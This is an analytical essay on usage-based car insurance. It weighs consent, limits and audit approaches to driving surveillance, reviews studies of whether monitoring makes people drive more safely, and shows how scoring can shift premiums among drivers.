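Drivers seem to want fairer prices but distrust the monitoring used to set them. In a survey for Arity, which Insurance Journal reported in December 2025, 53 per cent of respondents wanted insurers to use driving behaviour in pricing, but 89 per cent worried about privacy, higher premiums, unauthorised sharing or other uses of the data. The second figure is stronger evidence because Arity sells driving scores and the finding runs against its interest.

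### Consent as the test

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, gave the consent view its clearest statement. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, was voting on cases against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, two data brokers that bought location data from phone apps and sold it on. Under the FTC Act a practice is unfair if it causes or risks substantial injury, if people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if the benefits do not outweigh it. Ferguson took the steps in turn:

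1. A record of someone's precise movements exposes their most private affairs, so selling it in a form that identifies them risks serious harm.
2. People cannot avoid the harm, because the sale happens without their knowledge.
3. Advertisers can make good use of anonymised data, so the benefits of selling the identifiable kind do not outweigh the harm.

The middle step depends on people not knowing about the sale. Someone who knows about it and agrees to it could have avoided it, so the practice is no longer unfair in this sense. Ferguson also held that brokers must take reasonable steps to check that app users consented, and cannot knowingly ignore a lack of consent.

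Ferguson dissented from the FTC's decision to also charge the brokers with sorting people by sensitive traits. A private investigator, he argued, may lawfully watch someone walk into a church, conclude that the person practises that religion, and sell the conclusion to a client, but may not hide a camera inside the church. In his view, the law governs how the facts are obtained, and other laws deal with particular uses, such as rejecting a job applicant because of race. He thought any official list of sensitive traits would be arbitrary, and pointed out that the FTC's list included attending a political protest, which people do in public, but left out owning a gun.

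Ferguson would require consent to collect, use or sell either data about a person or conclusions drawn from that data. A company could therefore sell a driving score, or the braking records used to calculate it, only with the driver's consent.

State attorneys general have mostly made similar arguments. The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, sued GM over the data of more than 1.5 million Texans and said drivers "wanted to buy a car, not a comprehensive surveillance system". He alleges that GM deceived drivers in how it enrolled them and by not telling them it sold their data. Arity also relies on consent in its defense, and Insurance Journal quoted its claim that it helps people get an accurate insurance price "after they consent".

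The FTC described GM's conduct as an "egregious betrayal of consumers' trust", yet its order lets GM resume sharing data with consumer reporting agencies after five years if drivers agree. During the comment period, one member of the public objected that people are not paid when they agree to let companies sell their data. The FTC replied that drivers would have "the ultimate choice to opt out of most data collection". The FTC does not ask whether the bargain is a good one if a driver may refuse it. Christopher Cabaldon, who chairs the California Senate's privacy committee, supported AB 311 for a similar reason, saying that people should be able to use their driving data as they want.

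California's settlement with GM goes a little beyond consent, because Attorney General Rob Bonta also enforced the state's data minimisation rule. That rule applies to the company even when nobody has complained, which brings the settlement closer to the limits view.

### When consent is not enough

Commissioners Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter disagreed with Ferguson about sorting people by trait. In a joint statement on the Mobilewalla case, they backed the charge that selling groupings of people by medical condition, religious belief or attendance at protests was unfair in its own right. The legal scholar Daniel Solove gave a more general reason for doubting consent in a 2013 article, *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. He uses *privacy self-management* to mean the usual legal approach, which gives people notices and rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the benefits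 and drawbacks of each use.

Solove thinks people manage their own privacy badly for two sets of reasons. The first set is limits of attention and judgement. Most people do not read privacy notices, many who read them do not understand them, and those who understand them often lack the background to judge the risk. The way a company frames the choice can also sway people, as when GM put Smart Driver behind the same button as a tyre-pressure warning.

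The other reasons apply even to a patient and well-informed person. There are too many companies to keep track of. California alone has more than 575 registered data brokers, and reading a ten-minute notice from each would take about 96 hours. Pieces of data that seem harmless separately can also reveal a great deal together, and nobody can foresee all the combinations. Opponents of AB 311 argued that daily trips between home, work and school form a "behavioral fingerprint" that remains after a company removes names, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A California car insurance reform that actually makes sense*. The benefit of agreeing also usually comes at once, while the harm comes later, if at all. A driver who agrees to monitoring and gets a badge for smooth braking cannot estimate how much the data might raise their premium three years later.

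Californians can now send a single deletion request to every registered broker, which solves much of the problem of having so many brokers to contact. But this doesn't help anyone predict what a broker would have done with the data, and deletion doesn't always undo the effects of earlier use. Consumer Watchdog's *Do Policyholders Want Car Premiums To Be Determined By Secret AI?* points out that AB 311 would have let insurers train scoring models on drivers' data, and a model can still reflect those records after the insurer deletes them.

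Solove calls the problem a dilemma because consent often means little, but overriding it takes a choice away from people who would gladly have made it. Instead of simply forbidding more, he would have the law focus less on the moment data is collected and more on how it is used later, with some firm rules about what companies may do.

Consumer Watchdog, founded by the author of Proposition 103, calls the scheme voluntary in name but coercive for anyone short of money. California drivers must buy motor insurance, and if those who accept tracking get a discount, those who refuse may pay more. Becca Cramer, speaking for the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, told senators that AB 311 would create surveillance pricing "for a product Californians are legally required to purchase". Opponents also expected the scores to do the most harm to people who drive late at night or in crowded cities, who are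 more likely to be poor or to belong to a racial minority.

Workers can have even less room to refuse monitoring. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, studied American long-haul truckers for her book *Data Driven* (2022). Federal rules require most of them to carry an electronic device that logs their driving hours, so that tired drivers stop and rest. Truckers cannot refuse the device and keep the job. Levy argues that they drive tired largely because companies pay them by the mile, which the device does not change. She also argues that companies have added their own supervision of drivers to the equipment the law requires. The truckers lose power even though they know about the monitoring.

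Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, holds the most sweeping version of the limits view. In *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2020) defines surveillance capitalism as an economic order in which companies treat people's lives as a resource they can take for "hidden commercial practices of extraction, prediction, and sales". She argues that prediction leads to control, because the surest way to predict what people will do is to steer them. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* quotes a software developer from her book who imagines knowing that someone should not be driving, and says "we can just shut your car down". WBUR (2019), introducing a programme about the book, described a hypothetical insurer that raises a driver's rates in real time, imposes curfews or locks the engine.

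Insurers today mostly just adjust a premium at renewal, but Zuboff's objection does not depend on WBUR's scene coming true. Ben-Shahar considers a programme that gets people to brake more gently by offering them money a success, while Zuboff sees it as a small case of what she fears, a company shaping people's behaviour for its own profit. She does not think better terms would fix this. In a 2019 interview with the Guardian, she compared letting people own their data to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work, when the real question is whether children should work at all.

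A ban would also apply to people who would benefit from monitoring. A 2024 Consumer Reports survey found a median saving of $120 a year from telematics, with larger savings for Black and Latino drivers than for white and Asian drivers. That result seems at odds with the prediction that scoring would hurt minorities, although some drivers in the survey paid more, which an average can hide.

### Contextual integrity

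If the law is to bar some uses and allow others, it needs a way to tell them apart. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers one. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, summarise her theory, *contextual integrity*, which defines privacy as a right to an "appropriate" flow of information. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which people gave the information. Four things describe those norms:

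- the context, such as medical care or roadside assistance
- the actors, meaning whom the information is about, who sends it and who receives it
- the type of information
- the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which it passes from one to another, such as "in confidence" or "only in an emergency".

In GM's case the context was a service for drivers. Cars sent hard-braking records to GM on the understanding that GM would show drivers how they were doing. When GM sold the records to LexisNexis, the type of information stayed the same, but it went to a new recipient, on new terms, for use in insurance pricing. On Nissenbaum's theory that is a breach whether or not the customer agreed to it at the dealership. If the same car crashed and OnStar sent its location to an ambulance crew, the recipient would also be new, and the driver might be unconscious and unable to consent. The theory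 would still accept this flow, because it fits what people expect of an emergency service.

Critics say the theory favours existing customs over new ones that might be better, and gives little guidance on whose values should count. Monitoring can also become customary if it lasts long enough. Insurers in the other 49 states already use telematics, and drivers may come to expect it.

Wernick and colleagues found a further difficulty when they used the theory to survey 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens air passengers' booking records for possible criminals, generally without the passengers' knowledge. They asked what rate of false positives, innocent people whom the software flags, would be acceptable for the sake of safety. Respondents accepted 14.7 per cent for air travel, or about 26 people on a flight carrying 180 innocent passengers, and 9.7 per cent for sea travel. The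 researchers suggest that Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, or that people find it hard to weigh harm that happens to others. If the second explanation is right, public expectations are a poor guide when monitoring everyone harms only a few people, such as wrongly scored drivers.

### Outside inspection

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a charge against Facebook over tools that let employers show job adverts only to men. The ACLU's lawyer had trouble finding women to bring the case, because a woman who never saw an advert for a roofing job had no rejection to complain about. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," the lawyer explained (Katyal, 2026, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

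Insurance prices can hide a pattern in the same way. Suppose an insurer uses a scoring model that results in late-shift workers being charged 10 per cent more than day workers with identical claims records. A late-shift cleaner quoted $695 would not see that a day worker pays $632, even if she had received a clear notice and given full consent. Someone with thousands of quotes could find the gap by sorting them. Supporters of the inspection view therefore want an *audit*, an examination of a system's data, workings or results against a stated standard by someone other than its operators. Many also want evidentiary rights, so that a person who brings a challenge can obtain the records needed to prove it.

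Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, accepts that algorithmic decisions often do more good than harm, but notes that one mistake can ruin a poorer person who loses a job, a home or insurance. She sees property law as the main obstacle to accountability, because companies treat their models as trade secrets and courts have refused to let criminal defendants examine the code of software that produced evidence against them. In her article, first published in 2019, she doubted that American legislators would act soon, so she looked for pressure from inside companies. She proposes codes of conduct, written assessments of a system's likely effects on people, and legal protection for employees who reveal trade secrets to expose wrongdoing.

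Consumer groups would rather have outsiders inspect the models. In *Oppose AB 311* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America granted that telematics shows "some promise" for safer driving. It opposed the bill mainly because insurers could file their models confidentially, and it wanted regulators, advocates and the public to be able to see how the algorithms work. It also wanted insurers to run a *disparate impact* analysis, which compares results across groups such as races even when the model never uses race. The federation differs most clearly from Zuboff in that it would accept scoring if enough people could check it. It had published a model for such checks, which AB 311 cited but did not follow. Inspection of this kind has already begun for older pricing factors in Illinois, where the consultancy ORCAA studied how age, credit score and location affect car insurance prices.

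*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines who challenged AI systems in 43 disputes. People usually acted for themselves when the harm was tangible and clearly theirs, while public-interest groups stepped in when it was spread thinly or hard to trace to anyone. Both met resistance from companies and public bodies, which denied responsibility, played down the harm or kept their systems out of view. The study covers only well-documented disputes, so it leaves out harms that nobody noticed, and the need for outside inspection may be greater than these cases suggest. Regulators also do not always have enough power. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, ignored European privacy fines because it had no assets or offices in the EU.

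Inspection also costs money. California's insurance department estimated that AB 311 would need 14 more staff and about $3.6 million a year, with no new income to cover it. Roger Niello, vice chair of the Senate's insurance committee, thought the cost was probably why the bill stalled. The department also objected that insurers could shift responsibility to telematics vendors it does not regulate. A regulator with the right to inspect may therefore lack the staff to do so, or find that the records belong to a vendor outside its authority.

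### Where facts could settle the argument

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no measurement will settle Zuboff's objection to paying people to change their habits. But each view also relies on claims that evidence could support or undermine.

| Question | Answers that would help each view |
|---|---|
| Does monitoring change how people drive if they do not know about it? | If it does, the benefit view can claim that even hidden monitoring saves lives. If it does not, drivers must know about monitoring for it to make them safer, which helps the consent view. |
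| Who gains from scoring? | Lower prices for most drivers, including poorer ones, would help the benefit view. Gains that go mainly to insurers, or losses that fall on shift workers and city drivers, would help the limits view. |
| Can people detect the harm done to them? | If they can, through notices and their own files, the consent view's remedies are workable. If only someone with many people's records can, that helps the inspection view. |
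| Do safeguards work? | Built-in limits on what a system keeps and shares would help the benefit view, by making legally required monitoring safer to accept. Effective notices would help the consent view, and effective audits the inspection view. If none of them work, the case for bans grows. |

The answers may not all favour one side. If hidden scores predict claims well but do not make driving safer, supporters of the benefit view could no longer argue that monitoring saves lives. They would have to defend secrecy on price alone, and an insurer that asks first can base prices on driving just as well. Audits could also find harm reliably but change little if the auditor cannot make a company correct it. The inspection view would then be right about detection, but audits would help drivers only if combined with firm limits or a regulator with power to enforce them.

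## Does monitoring change behaviour if people do not know about it?

Monitored drivers can have fewer crashes than other drivers for two reasons. The *incentive effect* is the change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is recording your driving and that the result matters. The *selection effect* is the difference between groups that arises because certain people choose monitoring, or because an insurer chooses whom to keep. Only the incentive effect requires drivers to know about the monitoring, because an insurer can rank them using data they don't know exists.

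Suppose 1,000 careful drivers have 40 crashes a year between them, and 1,000 careless drivers have 80. If only the careful drivers sign up for monitoring, without driving any differently, the monitored group has half as many crashes as the other, but the total is still 120. If monitoring instead persuades the careless drivers to slow down, and their crashes fall to 60, the total falls to 100. An insurer may profit in either case, but only the second makes anyone safer. Ben-Shahar's argument that tracking saves lives therefore depends on the incentive effect.

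### Claims during and after monitoring

Jin and Vasserman measured both effects with records on more than a million drivers in 22 American states from 2012 to 2016. They kept only policies covering one driver and one car, so that the insured person was also the driver. They counted liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly at fault in an accident involving someone else. Such accidents are harder to hide from an insurer than a scrape against a wall. New customers could join the monitoring programme only in their first six-month policy period, and around 10 to 20 per cent completed it.

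A plain comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would mix the two effects. Comparing the same monitored drivers during and after monitoring removes the selection effect, but it would also pick up anything else that changed over time, such as the state of the roads. Jin and Vasserman therefore used a *difference-in-differences* design. They took the change among monitored drivers and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same periods. Their simplest calculation, before any adjustment for differences between drivers, implies these average numbers of claims per driver per six months:

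| | First six months | Later periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in the first six months only | 0.032 | 0.039 | +0.007 |
| Never monitored | 0.045 | 0.044 | −0.001 |

Monitored drivers made more claims once the device was gone, while the other drivers' claims barely changed. The difference between the two changes was 0.008 claims, or 0.009 after Jin and Vasserman adjusted for the driver's record, vehicle, state, season and level of cover. The adjusted figure means that drivers made 23 per cent fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. The average driver had the device in the car for only 142 days of the first period. Scaled up to a full six months, the reduction is 29.5 per cent, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 30 per cent.

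In the first period, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims than comparable unmonitored ones. The incentive effect of 0.009 accounts for 64 per cent of that gap. The remaining 36 per cent comes from selection, since safer drivers were more likely to volunteer.

The driving score still predicted risk after monitoring ended, even though the drivers' improvement was temporary. In the next six months, the best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers were about 60 per cent safer than the unmonitored group, and the worst-scoring fifth were about 40 per cent riskier.

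In the revised abstract of their paper, Jin and Vasserman keep the 30 per cent figure and the finding that safer drivers volunteer. Their changes from 2021 concern the economics. They now consider a rule that would let customers take their data elsewhere, whereas they originally considered making the data public. They also put more weight on the limits to what the insurer can later earn from monitored customers. The 64 per cent figure comes from the 2021 text.

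This is strong evidence, but it does not come from an experiment. Jin and Vasserman could not observe how customers drove before they joined the insurer, so they inferred the improvement during monitoring from how much driving worsened afterwards. They found no sign that the two groups also diverged between later periods, when nobody was monitored. In addition, 27 per cent of the drivers who started monitoring did not finish, and the main analysis treats them as unmonitored. If people quit because they found they could not drive more safely, the estimate would be too high. But the estimated effect was larger when Jin and Vasserman included everyone who started and allowed for how long each person had the device.

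The estimate applies only to volunteers. People who refuse monitoring may be less able to change how they drive, so Jin and Vasserman think the effect on the average driver would probably be smaller.

They also could not separate the effect of the money from the *Hawthorne effect*, the tendency of people to behave differently because they know someone is observing them. They counted it as part of the incentive effect, reasoning that consumers "must be aware of the data collection to be incentivized for it". Drivers also received text messages and heard beeps when they did something that counted against them. The 30 per cent therefore combines the effects of awareness, feedback and money, none of which a hidden programme would have.

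### Improvement that comes from drivers leaving

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, studied a similar programme using daily driving data. Their records covered more than 100,000 new customers of a large American insurer in 15 states between March 2012 and November 2014, of whom about 40,000 chose monitoring. A plug-in device beeped when the driver braked hard, and customers could see their score each day. The insurer offered a permanent discount of up to 25 per cent, averaging 12 per cent, and never raised anyone's price.

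The average score rose from 62.05 in the first week to 67.87 in week 26, or 5.82 points. But about 35 per cent of customers left before the end. About 15 per cent left in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer told them their updated discount. Among drivers who stayed for all 26 weeks, the average score rose from 63.92 to 67.87, or 3.95 points. So about a third of the apparent improvement came from lower-scoring drivers leaving the sample.

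Soleymanian and colleagues then compared each driver with their own first week, which removes most of this distortion. The gain was 4.59 points by week 26, of which 2.57 points had appeared by the second week. Drivers seem to have adjusted almost at once, perhaps because the beep told them immediately what to avoid. The study has no data from before drivers plugged in the device, so it cannot show whether they had already improved on the day they did so. It also has no comparison group whose driving the insurer recorded without offering a discount.

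Financial incentives seem to have mattered as well as feedback. Drivers improved more in states with "no-fault" insurance, where premiums are usually higher, so a percentage discount is worth more. These states differ from the others in many ways, and *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, the journal version, claims only that economic incentives "correlate with" greater improvement.

### Separating awareness, feedback and money

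Insurance programmes usually combine recording, feedback and a discount, so only an experiment can show which of them changes driving. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, by Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025), is the most useful experiment for this question. They recruited American drivers through Facebook and Instagram, recorded their driving with a phone app for six weeks, and then randomly divided 1,449 of them into four groups for 12 weeks. Three groups received weekly feedback and tips and could earn up to $100 for safe driving. The fourth group knew the app was recording them but received no feedback or payment for driving well.

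Safety scores in the fourth group, which was only recorded, averaged 76.2 out of 100 before the trial, during it and in the six weeks afterwards. The other groups averaged between 78.8 and 79.4 during the trial. Compared with the fourth group, they sped 11 to 13 per cent less, braked hard 16 to 21 per cent less often and accelerated sharply 16 to 25 per cent less often. Their phone use did not change. According to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), Ebert blames this on the app's lenient scoring, which in effect gave an "A" to the average participant, who handled the phone for 6 per cent of driving time.

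This result suggests that awareness of recording does little on its own. But even the fourth group knew about the app from the first day, so the trial could not detect an improvement that happened as soon as people installed it. People's own reports cannot replace a baseline recorded without their knowledge. In the exit survey, 53 per cent of the fourth group agreed that the programme had helped them be safer drivers, although their scores had not changed.

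Ebert and colleagues also found that most of the gains lasted for six weeks after feedback and payments ended. But the app was still recording during those weeks and the drivers knew it, so the result does less than they suggest to ease the worry that drivers behave well only while monitored. In Jin and Vasserman's study, claims rose again once the device was gone.

Safer scores may not mean fewer crashes. About 5 per cent of drivers reported a crash during the study, both in the fourth group and in the three groups that received feedback and payment, but the trial was far too small to detect a difference in crashes. Penn Medicine reported Ebert's estimate that there could be 300,000 fewer American crashes if everyone enrolled. That estimate depends on safer scores leading to fewer crashes, and on people who do not volunteer responding as volunteers do.

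In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) tested feedback and payments separately and together in a trial run with the insurer Progressive. They assigned 2,020 customers to six groups for seven weeks. Progressive's app already measured how long customers held their phones, but the company did not use this to set prices at the time. Weekly messages comparing a driver with similar people did not reduce phone use on their own, and neither did a payment of up to $50 at the end. The two together reduced it by 15 to 21 per cent compared with the control group. Only about 12 per cent of invited customers joined the trial, and all of them knew that it was about distracted driving. The control group may therefore have become more careful too, which would make the measured effects too small.

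Studies of feedback without payment suggest the same. Cevolini and colleagues followed 498 new customers of an insurer in a western European country for 35 weeks. The insurer's app gave customers scores but offered no discount or reward for a good one, and they found no long-term improvement on average. Of the 212 customers with at least eight weeks of scores, 30 improved over time, 42 got worse, and the rest showed no clear trend. The 30 may be an overestimate, because they used a lenient statistical test under which about 20 drivers with no real trend would appear to improve by chance. Most customers hardly looked at the feedback, and the median time spent in the app was 12 seconds a week.

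Drivers who began with very low scores tended to improve, while those who began with very high scores tended to get worse. Cevolini and colleagues suggest that coaching can help bad drivers more than good ones. But drivers who have an unusually bad first week will usually do better in later weeks even without coaching, and those who have an unusually good first week will usually do worse.

Cevolini and colleagues also summarise three older field studies:

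- Wouters and Bos fitted recorders to company vehicles and compared them with similar vehicles over 12 months. Accidents fell by 20 per cent overall, but the fall was statistically significant in only some of the fleets. The drivers received feedback but no insurance discount.
- Farmer, Kirley and McCartt monitored 85 newly licensed teenagers near Washington, D.C., for 24 weeks and reported the results to their parents through a website. Driving did not change significantly, and the parents rarely visited the site. With so few drivers, the study could have missed a modest improvement.
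- Bolderdijk, Knockaert and colleagues (2011) paid about 150 young drivers for keeping to the speed limit. Speeding fell modestly, then rose again when the payments stopped.

The fleet result is the main evidence that recording can work without insurance money, but employees have other reasons to care what a recorder shows, since their manager may see it. *Provision of telematics research* (Tong, Lloyd and colleagues, 2015), a review for Britain's transport department, found reductions of 0 to 30 per cent in fleet accidents, with 20 per cent the most reliable figure. The gains usually faded once feedback and rewards ended. A "supportive environment" also seemed to matter, and drivers would not have one if nobody had told them about the recorder.

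More recent work is broadly consistent with these findings. In *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety*, drivers of average risk sped less often and by smaller margins during reward challenges, while high-risk drivers improved only partly. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026), on driver coaching in Britain and Nigeria, describes the field studies as "convergent evidence that telematics feedback can change measured behaviour". Several of the studies it cites combined feedback with money, so they do not show that feedback alone is enough to change behaviour.

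### What hidden monitoring can and cannot do

None of these studies recorded a group of drivers without their knowledge and compared them with drivers who knew, so the effect of hidden monitoring has to be inferred. The studies do differ in how much the drivers knew, which roughly matches the three forms of undisclosed monitoring:

| What the driver does not know | Closest evidence | What happened |
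|---|---|---|
| That anyone is recording (unknown collection) | None of the studies above | The driver has nothing to respond to |
| That the data affect a price (unknown use) | The recorded-only group in Ebert and colleagues; the feedback-only group in Delgado and colleagues; Cevolini and colleagues' customers | Little or no average improvement |
| How the data affect the price (unknown effect) | Jin and Vasserman's drivers | About 30 per cent fewer claims while monitored |

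The last row shows that an insurer can keep its formula private and still get safer driving. Knowing which habits counted and roughly what discounts were possible was enough for the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study. This weakens one argument for publishing scoring formulas, though drivers may need them for other reasons, such as checking for errors.

General Motors' Smart Driver fits the second row at best. Its users saw feedback but did not know that General Motors sold their data to LexisNexis and Verisk, which supply insurers, so the sales could not have given them a financial reason to drive better. The closest comparison is the customers Cevolini and colleagues studied, most of whom did not improve. Smart Driver may have helped a few people who liked the feedback, but drivers who did not know they had joined could not have responded at all.

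Selling secretly recorded driving data could still help insurers tell risky drivers from safe ones. Jin and Vasserman's scores predicted later claims even though people earned them while trying to impress the insurer. A secret score would record ordinary driving and might predict claims just as well or better, but their data can't test this because it includes no secretly recorded drivers. Insurers would also not learn who volunteers to be monitored, as they do in an open programme.

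Sorting drivers by a hidden score might change behaviour indirectly. If the score raised a premium enough, a risky driver might sell the car or drive less without knowing why the price had risen. But the driver could just as easily move to an insurer that had not seen the score, as GM drivers with higher quotes had reason to try. Neither response gives the driver a reason to drive more carefully, for example by leaving more space behind the car in front.

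A stronger objection is that monitoring can deter people even if they do not know exactly when or where it happens. Police who announce that they use unmarked speed cameras can slow drivers down even on roads without cameras, because drivers know that the cameras exist and that they can be penalised for speeding. Before March 2024, most GM owners had no such warning about their cars. An insurer that wanted this kind of deterrence would have to tell drivers that it scores them, even if it did not tell them about each recording.

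Studies with "silent" baselines come closest to a direct comparison of covert and announced monitoring of drivers. According to Tong and colleagues, researchers in these studies install a device and collect data for a while before they offer feedback or rewards. However, drivers may know about the device during the silent period and already be driving more carefully because of it. Tong and colleagues call this the "installation effect" and found that it tends to wear off. If it is present during the silent period, researchers will underestimate the effect of open monitoring. If it wears off during the rewarded period, the rewards will seem less effective than they are.

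### Holding back from lawful acts

Knowing about monitoring can also make people avoid things they have a right to do, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. A perfectly hidden programme would not have this effect. But people who learn of one hidden programme may suspect others, so the effect can continue after the secret is out.

Driving scores could lead to this, since many of them penalise lawful driving, such as trips at night or in rush hours. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) used artificial data modelled on a real Canadian insurance programme to search for changes that would lower a given driver's predicted claims. For one evening commuter with at least one instance of extreme braking and acceleration, one recommendation included giving up rush-hour driving. Another moved the driving to the morning rush hour. Either could mean changing jobs or working hours. Because the drivers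 were not real, the study shows only what a model can recommend and doesn't measure what people do.

There is less evidence that drivers cut back on or reschedule their trips. Soleymanian and colleagues found that hard braking fell by 21 per cent over six months but mileage did not fall, even though it was a major component of the score. Drivers under 35 even drove slightly more by the end. Tong and colleagues likewise report that, in randomised trials of pay-as-you-drive insurance, incentives did not change how far or when people drove. Some Tesla customers did shift their commutes by a few minutes to avoid penalised hours, but the change was small and these drivers knew the rule precisely. The simplest explanation is that drivers can easily brake more gently but still have to get to work.

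Total mileage is a poor measure of chilling effects, however. A driver who stops visiting a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting because the car records its location may drive as many miles each month as before. To detect this, researchers would need data on the kinds of trips people make, which such drivers would most want to keep private.

The best-known evidence of chilling comes from the internet. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting people's online communications on a large scale. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell immediately, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine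 Tucker used Google data from 11 countries on 282 search terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

These studies come closest to testing covert against announced monitoring, although they are not about driving. The surveillance had been going on for years before the news broke in June 2013, so the main change was that people knew about it. Some readers appear to have avoided the articles afterwards, which they had no reason to do while the programme was secret.

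Neither study had a comparison group that remained unaware of the monitoring. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months earlier, could have temporarily raised traffic, which would then have fallen even without the revelations. Marthews and Tucker partly address this by comparing sensitive terms with less sensitive ones in the same countries. Both studies also use totals, so they cannot show whether individuals stopped reading or switched to a more private service.

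It is hard to estimate from these effects how much drivers would change their behaviour. A reader can easily skip an article, while a driver may have no other way to reach a hospital. People may also fear an intelligence agency more than an insurer. On the other hand, cars record where people physically go. Other experiments cited by Soleymanian and colleagues found that people felt violated and trusted a company less merely because it had access to their personal data. Those experiments measured attitudes rather than trips, so they make a chilling effect on drivers plausible but don't show that it happens.

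### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would use cars that already record driving, so that every group has the same equipment. Researchers would randomly assign drivers to four groups and change only what they know:

1. The first group learns nothing about the recording until the study ends.
2. The second learns that the car records their driving.
3. The third also learns that the record will affect their insurance price.
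4. The fourth also receives regular feedback.

The difference between the first and second groups would show the effect of awareness alone. The third group would add the effect of money, and the fourth the effect of feedback. To separate lasting habits from good behaviour under observation, researchers would need to keep collecting data after the discounts end, and then after drivers learn that the recording has stopped. They should also track night driving and the variety of places people visit, to detect whether monitoring discourages legitimate trips.

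The study would have to be large if it counted claims rather than hard braking. In Jin and Vasserman's data, the average driver made 0.05 liability claims in six months, with a standard deviation of 0.32. With those figures, researchers would need about 16,000 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in claims over six months. Ebert and colleagues had about 360 in each group. Tong and colleagues judged that even an ordinary randomised trial of telematics insurance would be expensive and slow, and that people who agree to take part would differ from those who refuse.

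The group that is not told about the recording cannot fully consent to it, and recording them anyway would repeat the conduct the study is meant to examine. Researchers could ask everyone to join a general study of driving, tell them that some details will be withheld, and let them delete their data at the end. But people who agree to that may suspect that the car is recording them, in which case they would no longer be unaware.

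A carmaker or insurer that already holds such data could avoid much of this problem. When it has to tell customers about past recording, it could send the notices in a random order over several months. Researchers could then compare drivers who had been notified with those who had not, without recording anyone who was not already being recorded. Some drivers would switch off the recording once they knew, and they would probably differ from those who left it on. Insurers would still see crash claims from both groups.

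## Who gains and who pays when driving is scored

An insurer can profit from knowing who drives safely even if nobody drives any differently. Some of the drivers it identifies as safe will pay less, but other people may pay more, including people no insurer has scored.

### Three drivers in one pool

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla cost an insurer $300, $600 and $900 a year in claims on average. They are the same age and have the same car, address and clean record, so insurer A cannot tell them apart. It charges each of them the average, $600, and breaks even, ignoring overheads.

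Insurer B then offers monitoring, learns that Ana is a safe driver and offers her cover for $500. She saves $100 a year and insurer B earns $200 from her. Insurer A still has Ben and Carla, who together cost it $1,500 but pay only $1,200, so it raises their price to $750 each. Ben now pays well above his cost, so insurer B scores him too and attracts him with an offer of $700. Only Carla stays with insurer A, which has to charge her $900.

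| | Claims cost | Price before scoring | Price after scoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $300 | $600 | $500 | −$100 |
| Ben | $600 | $600 | $700 | +$100 |
| Carla | $900 | $600 | $900 | +$300 |
| Total | $1,800 | $1,800 | $2,100 | +$300 |

Economists call this *unravelling*. When the safest drivers leave a pool, the average cost of insuring the rest rises, and the higher price gives the next-safest drivers a reason to leave. In this example the three drivers together pay $300 more than before, and insurer B keeps all of it as profit. Ben would probably say that monitoring saved him $50, because he compares his $700 with insurer A's $750. He has forgotten, or never knew, that he would have paid $600 if nobody had been scored.

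If other insurers could see the scores too, they would compete for Ana and Ben until the prices came close to $300, $600 and $900. The drivers would then pay $1,800 in total, as they did at the start, though Carla would still pay far more than before.

### Why the pool did not unravel

Jin and Vasserman estimated the strength of such forces in a real market. For 283,000 customers in three neighbouring Midwestern states, they calculated what the insurer and its five largest competitors would have charged each person. If many people turned down an offer that would have saved them money, Jin and Vasserman inferred that accepting it had some other drawback.

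By this method, the average driver would accept monitoring only for an expected gain of at least $93. The average driver also gave up $284 a year, or 36 per cent of the annual premium, by not moving to a cheaper insurer. Drivers' dislike of monitoring and their failure to switch insurers both slow unravelling. If Ben needs a gain of at least $93 to accept monitoring, he will refuse insurer B's offer to save him $50, and the unravelling stops after Ana leaves.

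Jin and Vasserman note that the $93 may reflect people's mistaken beliefs about the programme as well as lost privacy and extra effort. The figure ranged from about $10 to $187 across drivers and tended to be lower for safer drivers.

The insurer also did not raise its price for customers who refused monitoring, mainly because some state regulators resist any increase. Jin and Vasserman calculate that even without this constraint, its most profitable surcharge would have been only 2.7 per cent, because a larger one would have driven customers to competitors. Monitored drivers made up only 3 per cent of the market, so the pool of unmonitored drivers hardly changed.

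### The gain, and how much depends on safer driving

Jin and Vasserman valued the programme by comparing the market with a simulation of it without monitoring. With monitoring, drivers were better off by an average of $11.6 a year and the insurer earned $7.9 more per driver, while its competitors earned $6.2 less. The total gain was $13.3 per driver, or 1.7 per cent of the premium. These averages cover all drivers in the model, most of whom were not monitored.

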